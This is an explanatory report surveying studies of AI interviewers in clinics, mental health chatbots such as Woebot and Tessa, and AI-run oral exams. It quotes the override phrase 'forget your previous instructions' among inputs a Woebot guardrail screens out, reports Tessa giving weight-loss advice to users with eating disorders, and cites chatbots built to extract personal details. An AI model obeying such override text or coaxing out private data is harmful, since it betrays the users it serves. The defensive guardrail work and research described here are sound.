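After 50 conversations, AMIE had become too slow on the computers running it, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They predicted, reasonably, that quality would drop only minimally, but the study's main results combine the two models.

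Changing the language model behind an interviewer can change the questions even if the prompt stays the same, whereas a templated interview asks the same questions in the same order after moving to a faster server. Reading the prompt won't show how the questions have changed. The new model might ask about medication less often or accept vague answers more readily. The study's 100 conversations without a safety stop are therefore about 50 with each of two systems, and a clinic that wanted to use the Flash version would have direct evidence from only the second 50.

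Clinics can still use free-generation systems, because they can rerun their tests whenever the model changes, but any approval is temporary. A hospital that has checked a script needs to check it again only when someone edits it or medical guidance changes. With a language model, the hospital also needs a new check when the supplier withdraws the old version.

### PreA

The largest trial of a language model interviewer avoided this problem by freezing the chatbot before the first patient enrolled. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA runs on a small OpenAI model. It takes a patient's history in about nine turns, then writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

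The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. They analyzed results from 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Help from staff made no significant difference, so the main comparison is between the patients who used PreA alone and those who didn't use it.

| Measure | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation time | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
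| Doctor's rating of the report's help in coordinating care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

The doctors also needed time to read the reports, about 0.25 minutes with PreA and 0.07 without. Including this, their time per patient was

3.14 + 0.25 = 3.39 minutes with PreA

4.41 + 0.07 = 4.48 minutes without

which is still a saving of about 24%. In a crowded hospital that is a lot. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total interview time went up, but some of that may have replaced time in the waiting room.

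The doctors' ratings are weaker evidence for PreA than they appear, because the control group's "report" contained only the patient's age and sex, which doctors were unlikely to find helpful. The trial shows that PreA's report is better than almost no information. It can't show that a language model is better than a script, because no group filled in a questionnaire. A fixed list of questions like the one in the Toronto walk-in study might also have saved these specialists some time.

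The patients' ratings also call for some caution, since patients knew whether they had used PreA. Even sincere ratings may be a poor measure of quality. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the conversations. Patients can tell whether a chatbot was polite and easy to use, but probably not whether it left out an important question, such as whether they take blood thinners.

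Tao and colleagues measured consultation time, waiting time, doctors' workload, opinions of the service, and whether doctors' notes differed between the groups. The trial's outcomes did not include missed or delayed diagnoses, complications, emergency admissions, return visits, or false or alarming statements that PreA made to patients. Doctors read the report on the patient's own phone, so patients could presumably see the suggested diagnoses too.

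Without those outcomes, the shorter consultations are hard to interpret. A doctor might save 76 seconds because the history is already on the screen, in which case the patient loses nothing, or by not asking about something that PreA also missed. The second could leave the patient worse off, yet it would still appear as an improvement in the trial's results.

### Whether review catches omissions

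In Boston, doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of these (27%) they reported that they'd had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Across all 98 appointments, the share could be from 16% to 55%, depending on whether doctors had read the material for all or none of the other 38. Staff had to save each transcript securely and email it to the doctor, so a direct link to the clinic's records should help a great deal.

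The unread transcripts probably did little harm, because those doctors still saw their patients and could take a history themselves. But with guardrailed AMIE, the doctor can approve a diagnosis without speaking to the patient, so the review may be the last chance to notice that something is missing. The software does at least require the doctor to approve the message before it goes out.

The doctors' review did not reliably improve the result in the 60-case test. Doctors accepted AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Independent raters judged that the edits made the diagnosis better in 4 cases and worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the doctors had no training in this kind of review and that the raters may have disagreed with them. AMIE's diagnoses were also good to begin with, so edits had more room to make them worse than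 to improve them.

Doctors were better at removing false statements. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did, and the overseeing doctors consistently corrected them. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports a similar benefit for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

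A reviewing doctor can catch errors in a model's summary more easily than questions it failed to ask. In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could find that omission by comparing the note with the transcript. If AMIE had never asked where the pain was, the transcript wouldn't help, and the doctor would have to think of the question.

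A proposed diagnosis can make a reviewing doctor less likely to notice the model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists could see the whole image, whereas a doctor reviewing an interview sees only what the model's questions covered.

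Tao and colleagues looked for this problem in their trial. They trained software to tell the notes of doctors who had seen PreA's reports from the notes of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The result is somewhat reassuring, but doctors may write similar notes whether or not they have overlooked something. Also, roughly a quarter to a third of the doctors' entries were blank for each part of the record that the researchers compared with PreA's reports, such as the history or the diagnosis.

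Some omissions are easy to make visible. Guardrailed AMIE's note has fixed fields for things like allergies, medicines and past operations, and the software writes "N/A" in any field the conversation didn't cover. But the note doesn't have a field for every question that might matter, such as whether a patient with back pain has lost feeling in her legs. Doctors could write a short list of essential questions for each common complaint, and the software could mark any the model hadn't asked. The software could also show the doctor the history before the proposed diagnosis, so that the doctor forms an opinion first.

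None of these studies measured how many omissions a reviewing doctor catches. Researchers could measure this by taking real transcripts, removing one important question and its answer from each, and counting how often doctors ask for the missing information before they approve the diagnosis.

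## Mental health chatbots with written and generated replies

How much people tell an automated interviewer, and how readily they believe its replies, depends partly on whether they trust it. A doctor reviewing the answers can't recover a symptom that the patient chose not to mention. Mental health chatbots are useful for studying this trust because developers have built them with both written and generated replies. These chatbots offer support and aren't automated interviewers, since nobody uses the answers to decide a case, a diagnosis or a grade. But their users type painful things, the software has to interpret them, and its replies can change what users do next.

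### The Woebot trial

Woebot is a chatbot that leads people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they learn to notice and question negative thoughts. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared a rules-based version of Woebot with one in which a language model composed some of the replies. In October 2023, they began randomly assigning 160 American adults to use Woebot for two weeks, 79 with the rules-based version and 81 with the generative one. Participants didn't know which version they had. The study excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current suicide plan or intention.

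Both versions ask how the user feels, try to identify the problem, check with the user that they have got it right, and then offer an exercise. The generative version had several guardrails:

1. A classifier checks each typed message for a clear intention to harm oneself or others. It keeps such messages away from the language model and offers the user a list of helplines. (The rules-based version had this check too.)
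2. A second classifier looks for off-topic messages, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions", and steers the user back.
3. The prompt forbids the model to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, and supplies a stock apology for when it can't answer.
4. Microsoft's content filter screens both the prompt and the reply for harmful content.
5. Ordinary code checks the reply's format and looks for banned words before the user sees it.

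Neither group had a serious adverse event. Two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules on advice, diagnosis, offensive language or off-topic answers, but they noted four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The paper doesn't count these as failures in its results but calls them guardrail breaks in its discussion. In the fourth, the model told someone who had said only that they were "hungover" that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". In an interview, this reply would be the most worrying of the four, because the model made up a pleasant evening that the user hadn't mentioned, and no guardrail covered assumptions.

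| Measure | Rules-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Bond at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems understood correctly | 69% | 98% |
| Sessions per person | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 342 | 267 |

The trial was too small to detect modest differences, but the gap in understanding is large. Reviewers measured understanding by counting how often users agreed with the chatbot's description of their problem, which is a lenient test. In the paper's example, a user says that the day was stressful and that they feel depressed. The model suggests that the stress has left them feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much". The user had not linked the two before the model did. So 98% is the share of descriptions that users accepted, which may be higher than the share that were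 right.

People didn't like the chatbot more when it understood them better. In its own account of the trial, Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot, suggests that checking a guess with the user comes across as empathic even when the guess is imperfect. If so, a script can get much of the same benefit by asking "Am I hearing you correctly?"

In the generative group, 66% identified their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone had to choose one of the two versions, about two-thirds of each group chose "generative", so their guesses were almost unrelated to which version they had. This may be because the two versions were mostly the same. The model produced 2,207 replies for 81 people, or about 27 each, in conversations that averaged 267 exchanges, so only about a tenth of the exchanges involved generated text. Because the "generative" version mixed written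 and generated replies, the trial is weak evidence about a chatbot that generates every reply.

All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which also paid for the trial. The sample was too small to rule out rare harms. If a harm affected 3.6% of users within two weeks, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 81 people in the generative group experienced it. A 3.6% rate would mean 3,600 people harmed among 100,000 users. The model, text-davinci-003, is obsolete, and newer models would probably follow the rules better. In a note added in March 2024, Woebot Health said that it did not use language models to generate replies to users and that its writers developed all the text with clinical experts.

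### What Tessa's developers wrote

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. X2AI, a company later called Cass, ran the software.

Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe Tessa, a chatbot with an introduction and eight prewritten sessions on topics such as body image and exercise. An algorithm classified users' answers as positive, negative or unsure to select a suitable reply. The company platform that ran Tessa added a few general modules, including one for crises.

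The script also had serious faults. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user set "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The developers replaced this praise with neutral thanks, which no longer rewarded such answers but still didn't address their meaning.

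Tessa's crisis module mistook a comment about negative body talk for a sign of suicide risk. A user who was thinking about how to avoid such talk about her own body wrote, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". Tessa asked whether she had thought about suicide, then got stuck in a loop until the user gave up.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) cites a similar misplaced compliment as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. But Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe these replies as standard lines, and list the sorting algorithm among the remedies. A rule-based chatbot can also misplace a compliment, because a fixed line will not suit every answer.

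The developers found these faults by reading transcripts from 2,409 users, which took no more than 60 hours over six months. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. Tessa reduced college students' concerns about weight and shape in a later trial, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* (2023).

### What the vendor changed

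| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA puts Tessa on its website |
| Later in 2022 | Cass adds a feature that generates new answers |
| October 2022 | The head of another eating disorders charity reports that Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit |
| Early 2023 | By Cass's account, NEDA reports a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and Cass deals with it |
| March 2023 | NEDA tells volunteers that it will close its helpline and make more use of Tessa |
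| May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell publishes Tessa's weight-loss advice, and NEDA takes Tessa offline |

Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to her account in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa replied that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

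Accounts differ on who knew about the new feature. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that it was part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. She also said she didn't know which incident in early 2023 Rauws meant. In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, Fitzsimmons-Craft guessed that there had been a bug or "a feature turned on".

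Rauws said the advice about snacks was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. It might have come from the company's general stock of text. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*, a study of the same company's chatbot Tess, lists a module of eating tips, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

Of everyone involved, users seem to have known the least about Tessa's move to generated replies. In the developers' study, the introduction warned people that no one was monitoring the chat in real time and that Tessa might say odd things. Rauws said in defence that Tessa later gave disclaimers and told people to consult their healthcare provider, according to Futurism's account of Wall Street Journal interviews. No one involved has said that anybody told users when a language model began composing answers. After the shutdown, Thompson still described Tessa to VentureBeat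 as a "closed product".

She also told VentureBeat that malicious users had been trying to trick Tessa, and that even so only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off". That is about 25 messages, which sounds like very few until one of them reaches someone who is starving herself. It also puts the Woebot result in perspective. If Woebot's model had failed just as often, and independently each time, the chance of finding no failures in 2,207 replies would have been

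0.999²²⁰⁷ ≈ 11%

### Change control

Change control is an engineering rule that nobody may alter a working system until a named person has approved the change and someone has tested the result. By 2023, the public was using a different product from the one Tessa's developers had tested. Sharp and colleagues warn that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had already learned this from much smaller changes. When they added a reminder for people who hadn't entered an ID, users could no longer unsubscribe, and one sent increasingly furious messages before giving up. They recommended regular transcript reviews even for a finished program.

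Unauthorized changes are easy to detect in a scripted system. NEDA could have asked for a list of approved sentences and used software to flag anything Tessa displayed that wasn't on it. If the advice about snacks wasn't on the list, the software would have flagged it, whether a model generated it or someone at the company wrote it. The owner of a generative chatbot has no such list and must rely on the supplier's notices and on repeated tests. A contract should therefore require the supplier to leave new features off until the client approves them in writing.

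In 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's developers, said that AI wasn't ready for these users. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) later argued in *From Skepticism to Support* that specialized AI built by experts can help people at risk, while general-purpose AI often produces harmful content about eating disorders. They cite their own research for this, so independent tests would be valuable.

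### Whether people tell a machine more

The evidence is mixed on whether people will tell a machine what they would hide from a person. Many designers expect them to, because a machine can't disapprove of them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using these interviewers for topics such as money and sexuality.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared what 41 university students wrote in typed interviews about times when they had needed help with their studies. Each student was randomly assigned to a human interviewer or a small language model, and knew which it was. The AI interviews combined fixed main questions with generated follow-ups. Students wrote about 65% more text per interview with the AI, mainly because those interviews contained more than twice as many questions. Individual answers tended to be longer with the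 human interviewers, though this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

Students skipped questions 22 times, always with the AI. It may be easier to refuse a machine than a person. Skipping protects people who would rather not answer, but leaves gaps in the record. This is limited evidence about clinics because the topic wasn't very sensitive and the researchers discarded the first day's four AI interviews after the software malfunctioned.

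In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) had 373 people imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a sensitive question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. They measured people's willingness to disclose, without requiring anyone to reveal anything. Average willingness was 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor by text and 3.85 for a chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less open with chatbots than with humans, but the gap between the chatbot and the texting doctor could be due to chance (p = 0.15). People in the texting doctor group also tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine. The result may mostly reflect a preference for meeting a doctor in person.

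Actual use suggests more openness to chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a national survey, estimates that by 2025 about one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Most of them hadn't told anyone.

Scripted machines can also get people to talk. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on experiments in which 114 people answered personal questions from a human, a small robot and a smart speaker, with the machines' lines written in advance. The themes people talked about did not differ significantly across the three. However, *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* cites a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users shared more when it sounded unscripted. That would favour generated wording if users can tell it from scripted wording, but Woebot's users mostly couldn't.

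Software can get people to open up by sharing personal details first. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. The AI's replies contained more self-disclosure, and The Debrief reports that participants revealed more in return. A language model has no childhood or friendships to describe, so a clinic that used this method would be deceiving its patients.

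Disclosure can also harm the person who discloses. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots researchers built to extract personal details obtained significantly more of them than a harmless chatbot did. An interviewer should therefore ask only for facts that someone needs, even when people are willing to share more.

### Whether scripts drive people away

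People can give up on a scripted chatbot that misunderstands them. One Tessa user who tried to ask a question got the same stock reply three times and left, telling it to get in touch "when u get a brain". *From robots to chatbots* describes an experiment in which people rated generic replies worse than personal ones, especially when the chatbot claimed to be an expert. Designers would do better to present a scripted tool as a form that asks questions.

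However, trials show little sign that scripted chatbots lose more users overall. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 trials from before the release of ChatGPT and found that about 22% of people dropped out of the chatbot groups. Drop-out was higher when the chatbot had no human support. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people and found no significant difference in adherence between types of chatbot, though so few trials could easily miss a real one. Adherence was higher with emotionally responsive chatbots and with structured feedback, and a good script can at least provide structured feedback.

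The Woebot trial compares the two designs more directly. Seventy-three of the 79 people in the rules-based group and 73 of the 81 in the generative group answered the final question about their comfort with AI. The rules-based group also had more sessions and exchanges. They may have been more interested, or the script may have taken longer to reach the same point.

Average satisfaction scores can leave out the people a chatbot serves worst. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 people, those who dropped out before the first follow-up had higher depression scores at the start than those who stayed (9.2 against 7.3 on a scale that runs to 27). *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot among users who filled in a survey, so its result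 may also miss the people served worst. An automated interview should save partial answers and alert a person when someone leaves, because the people who leave may need help most.

### Trust in a listener and trust in an adviser

People find it hard to judge medical answers by reading them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), 300 people evaluated answers written by doctors or generated by a language model. Doctors had sorted the generated answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and on average they rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. This is clearer evidence of over-trust than lay people's preference for a language model's legal advice, because the researchers knew which answers were bad. The study doesn't show that fluent wording caused the over-trust. Testing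 that would require giving people the same wrong advice in stiff and in fluent wording, and recording whether they followed it.

Telling people that an AI wrote an answer probably won't make them much more careful. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 78% of people were satisfied with a medical message labelled as AI-written, and 82% with one labelled as human-written.

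Trust has different effects when people answer questions and when they take advice. A patient who trusts an interviewer may mention how much she drinks, and a doctor can then ask her about it. If she trusts a chatbot's advice, she may act on it before anyone has checked it. As with the choice of a matching threshold, whether more trust helps depends on how harmful wrong answers are. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, making the chatbot more persuasive makes its users worse off. A calorie target given to someone with an eating disorder could easily do that much harm.

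A warm, attentive chatbot makes people more willing to confide in it and more likely to believe its advice. Someone who has just confided in Tessa about her body, for example, is more likely to believe its diet tips. Guardrailed AMIE separates questions from advice, which is a sensible response to this problem because the patient can confide in the software while a doctor takes responsibility for the advice.

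General attitude surveys, like the one in the Boston study of AMIE, can't distinguish disclosure from over-trust. A clinic could measure disclosure by counting how many of the sensitive facts in their records patients mention in the interview. It could measure over-trust by counting how many of the chatbot's wrong statements volunteers would act on.

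## Oral examinations conducted by AI

In an oral examination, a student answers an examiner who can ask follow-up questions. As in a clinic, the student has to feel able to speak, but the answers also lead to a grade that others will compare with classmates' grades. The questions must therefore be about equally hard for every student, and no student should get hints that others don't get, unless the scoring allows for these differences. The university must also be able to defend the score on appeal by showing what the examiner asked, what the student said and why the answer earned its mark. In some places the law adds further duties.

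Universities have become interested in oral examinations again because a language model can now write a good essay or program, so good written work is weaker evidence that the student understands it. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) points out that conditions vary between candidates whether the same human examiners see them one after another or different examiners see them at the same time.

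### The New York University examinations

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos ran the best-known AI oral examinations, in a course on AI product management at New York University's Stern School of Business. Their students had submitted thoughtful projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision from their own work in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe a final examination that went like this:

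1. A voice agent checked the student's identity.
2. A second agent asked about the student's own project, including its goals, data, measures of success and possible failures.
3. A third agent discussed one of eight real cases from the course, such as the property company Zillow's home-buying program.
4. Three language models marked the transcript.

The agents composed their questions during the conversation. Thirty-six students took the examination in autumn 2025, averaging 22 minutes each, and 37 took it in spring 2026, averaging 30. They took it at home, at any time they chose in a nine-day window, and recorded themselves with a webcam.

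The AI examinations were cheap to run. Marking cost about $0.29 per student in the autumn and $0.96 in the spring, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice calls. A larger course that used up its subscription would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute examination. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the 36 autumn students. Writing a new examination and its marking criteria took four to eight hours.

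### Stacked questions, changed questions and uneven cases

The most damaging fault was stacking, in which the agent asked several questions at once. In one turn it asked who a product's user was, what decision that user would make differently, what the product's main measure of success was, and which other measure might suffer. The prompt forbade more than one question per turn, but 31% of the agent's question turns in the autumn contained at least two. For the spring, the researchers added software that detected stacked turns and made the model write new ones, and the share fell to 11%.

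The researchers told the models marking the transcripts to consider only the parts a student had answered, to avoid penalizing confused students. This helped a student who lost track of four questions, but it also let another answer the two easiest and skip the rest.

The agent also reworded questions when students asked it to repeat them. A reworded question may be easier or harder than the original, so asking for a repeat could change the examination. Ipeirotis and Rizakos tried to fix this only through the prompt, which told the agent to repeat the exact question. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and they don't report how many times the agent reworded a question. Ordinary code could store each question and replay it word for word.

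The clearest case for using code is the choice of case study. The prompt told the agent to choose one of the eight at random. In the first week it chose Zillow in 6 of 7 examinations. If it had chosen fairly, the chance that any one case would come up at least six times in seven would have been

8 × (7 × 7 + 1) / 8⁷ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. The researchers removed Zillow from the list, and the agent then chose predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 examinations. Early candidates could have told later ones what to prepare. In the spring, code drew the case instead. All eight came up, and none went to more than 8 of the 37 students.

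A fair draw gives every student the same chance of getting a hard case, but the cases may still differ in difficulty. Nobody measured their difficulty, and about five students per case would have been too few to measure it well.

Two other faults bothered students. The software treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call, so the agent asked "Are you there?" while students were thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't solve this, and the researchers plan to try 30. The first version also used a voice cloned from a professor's conference speech, and students found the voice aggressive ("Make it less mean"). A calmer stock voice ended those complaints. NYU Stern now offers the examiner as a service. The examiner asks one question at a time, and code sets the topics before the call.

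### Marks and student opinion

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each marked the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as risk and the design of experiments. Each then read the other two models' marks and reasons and could revise its own. Finally, Claude combined everything into a score out of 20.

In the autumn, all three models initially gave the same mark only 29% of the time, but this rose to 74% after they had read each other's marks. In the spring, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The later figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because the models were no longer marking independently. First-round scores depended considerably on which model did the marking. In the autumn, Gemini's average was 16.3 and Claude's was 13.0, a large gap for students near a grade boundary.

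The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn examinations. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but after reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor agreed with most of their lower scores. The stricter models may have been right, especially since the instructor knew which topics the course had taught badly and was inclined to be lenient about them. But an instructor may also accept a detailed argument for a lower mark too readily, as the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that a proper test would have experts mark the transcripts without seeing the models' scores.

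Thirty students answered a survey in the autumn and 32 in the spring, before they knew their grades.

| Opinion | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| The examiner seemed fair | 33% | 56% |
| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| It measured my understanding worse than a written exam would | 50% | 41% |
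| It measured my understanding better | 20% | 22% |
| I would prefer an AI oral exam in future | 13% | 25% |

Most students agreed that the examination tested their understanding, but those who thought a written exam did this better outnumbered those who thought it did this worse by about two to one. The clarity rating improved greatly after the researchers reduced stacking, though they made other changes at the same time. Some students complained that adapting the questions to each candidate was unfair. Only two students asked for a new mark, and neither got one.

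### An examination on students' own code

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a larger trial at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in spring 2026. In an operating systems course, 247 students wrote programs, with AI help allowed, and then answered three typed questions about them in 16 minutes. Across 546 sittings, model fees averaged at most $1.37 per sitting. In a course with human examiners, 21 staff had needed about 180 hours to give each of 628 students two five-minute oral examinations.

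This mixed design has more rules than the first New York version. Before each exercise, the software generated a pool of topics, and staff removed about 15% of them as unfair or unsuitable. During the examination, code gave the model a short list of topics, and the model turned one into a question about particular lines of the student's program. The model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The next question was meant to be harder after a score of 4 or more and easier after a score of 2.5 or less. A second model then marked the transcript, and a third reviewed the program without seeing the transcript.

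Marking was very consistent. When the researchers ran the marking model five more times on each of 50 transcripts, a typical transcript's scores varied by less than two points out of 100. But a student who took another examination could get quite a different score. Students' scores on two exercises had a correlation of only 0.313. If *r* is the correlation between two sittings, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *n* sittings:

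reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two sittings give a reliability of 0.48, and it would take nine to reach 0.8, a common target for tests that affect people's futures. These figures understate the reliability, because the two sittings covered different programs and a student may have understood one better than the other. The human examiners in the course of 628 students did about as well, with a correlation of 0.34 between their two short examinations. If a university defends a grade by showing that the software would mark the transcript the same way again, it answers only part of a student's complaint, because she may also object that other questions would have shown what she knew.

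Students filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results. Eighteen contested only the review of the program, and five contested the oral score. Staff upheld all five, about 1% of results, but they reviewed only the cases that students raised, and the others probably contained some errors too. One error in the program review affected 148 of 216 students on the third exercise. The reviewing model had deducted points for a fault in a file that staff had supplied. Because the model repeated the same mistake, the course could give every affected student 7 points back on that part of the grade, including those who hadn't appealed. A badly worded follow-up question that only one student saw is much harder to find.

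### Tests that adapt without generating text

An examination can respond to a student without composing anything. In a conversation-based assessment, designers write the whole dialogue beforehand, including its branches. Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, has built versions in which students talk to animated characters. Suppose a student has to say how a shop could find out whether a new checkout page increases sales. The program sorts the answer into one of four groups, each with its own approved reply:

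| The student's answer | Next line |
|---|---|
| Compares two randomly chosen groups of customers | The next task |
| Compares two groups but doesn't say how to choose them | "How would you decide who sees each page?" |
| Is relevant but vague | "Can you say more about that?" |
| Is missing or off topic | "What could you compare the new page with?" |

Of the last two replies in the table, "Can you say more about that?" gives the student no hint, whereas "What could you compare the new page with?" reveals that the answer involves a comparison. A designer can see this in advance and award fewer points for an answer that follows the second. The weak point is sorting the answers, because if the software mistakes a correct but unusual answer for a vague one, the student gets the wrong branch, much as a locked-out tenant can get questions about a court case.

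A computerized adaptive test goes further and measures the difficulty of each question in advance. It is a retrieval-only system with a bank of fixed questions. Test makers first give the questions to many people and use the results to put difficulty and ability on one scale, which is called calibration. In the simplest model, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

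P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a student's ability equals a question's difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Such a question reveals the most about the student's ability because the result is hardest to predict. After each answer, the program estimates the student's ability again and chooses the unused question whose difficulty is closest to the new estimate.

Suppose the bank has questions of difficulty −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The program assumes that abilities in the class follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable ability is then the value for which

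θ = questions answered correctly − number a student of ability θ should get right

Amira and Ben both start with the question of difficulty 0. Amira gets it right. Her estimated ability is 0.40, because a student of that ability has a 60% chance of getting the question right, and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Ben gets it wrong, so his estimated ability is −0.40.

| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First question (difficulty 0) | Right | Wrong |
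| Estimated ability | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Difficulty of the next question | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second answer | Wrong | Right |
| Estimated ability | 0.08 | −0.08 |

Each student has answered one of two questions correctly, but Amira's score is slightly higher because her second question was harder. The small gap is appropriate after only two questions, and a real test would ask many more. The students' scores are comparable even though they saw different questions, and an appeals committee could repeat the calculation by hand.

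The Bar-Ilan examiner also moves between easy, medium and hard questions, but these levels are labels rather than measurements of difficulty. An average answer score of 4 leads to an oral score between 90 and 96 if the student answered at least one question labelled hard, and to a lower range otherwise. If the model turns a "hard" topic into an easy question, the student gets too much credit. Nobody can calibrate these questions beforehand, because each one concerns particular lines of one student's program and no one has answered it before.

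A bank of fixed questions can't cover why a particular student designed her project as she did. Templates can help with programming. Sarne and colleagues describe earlier systems that analyze a student's program and fill templates with its line numbers and variable names. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) proposes asking what happens at a certain point when the student's program runs on a random input. Software can find the correct answer by running the program, so it could mark a question like "What is the value of total after the third loop?" without a language model. This method doesn't work for essays or for questions about why the student chose one design over another.

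Students can also record answers to the same scripted questions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos mention a course in which 600 students answered on video, but people still had to mark the recordings. McMaster University's *A scalable asynchronous interview format for oral exams* describes another format without a live examiner.

### How a follow-up question gives away the answer

*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pilot in which a language model examined one student by text. The model asked how to estimate a planet's size using Bayesian inference. The student replied, rather vaguely, that this method can take account of the usual size of such planets and update as more data arrive. The model then asked what roles the prior distribution, the likelihood function and the posterior distribution would play. This question listed the three parts of a good answer, none of which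 the student had named. The system was supposed to give hints only if the student agreed, but this question was not labelled as a hint.

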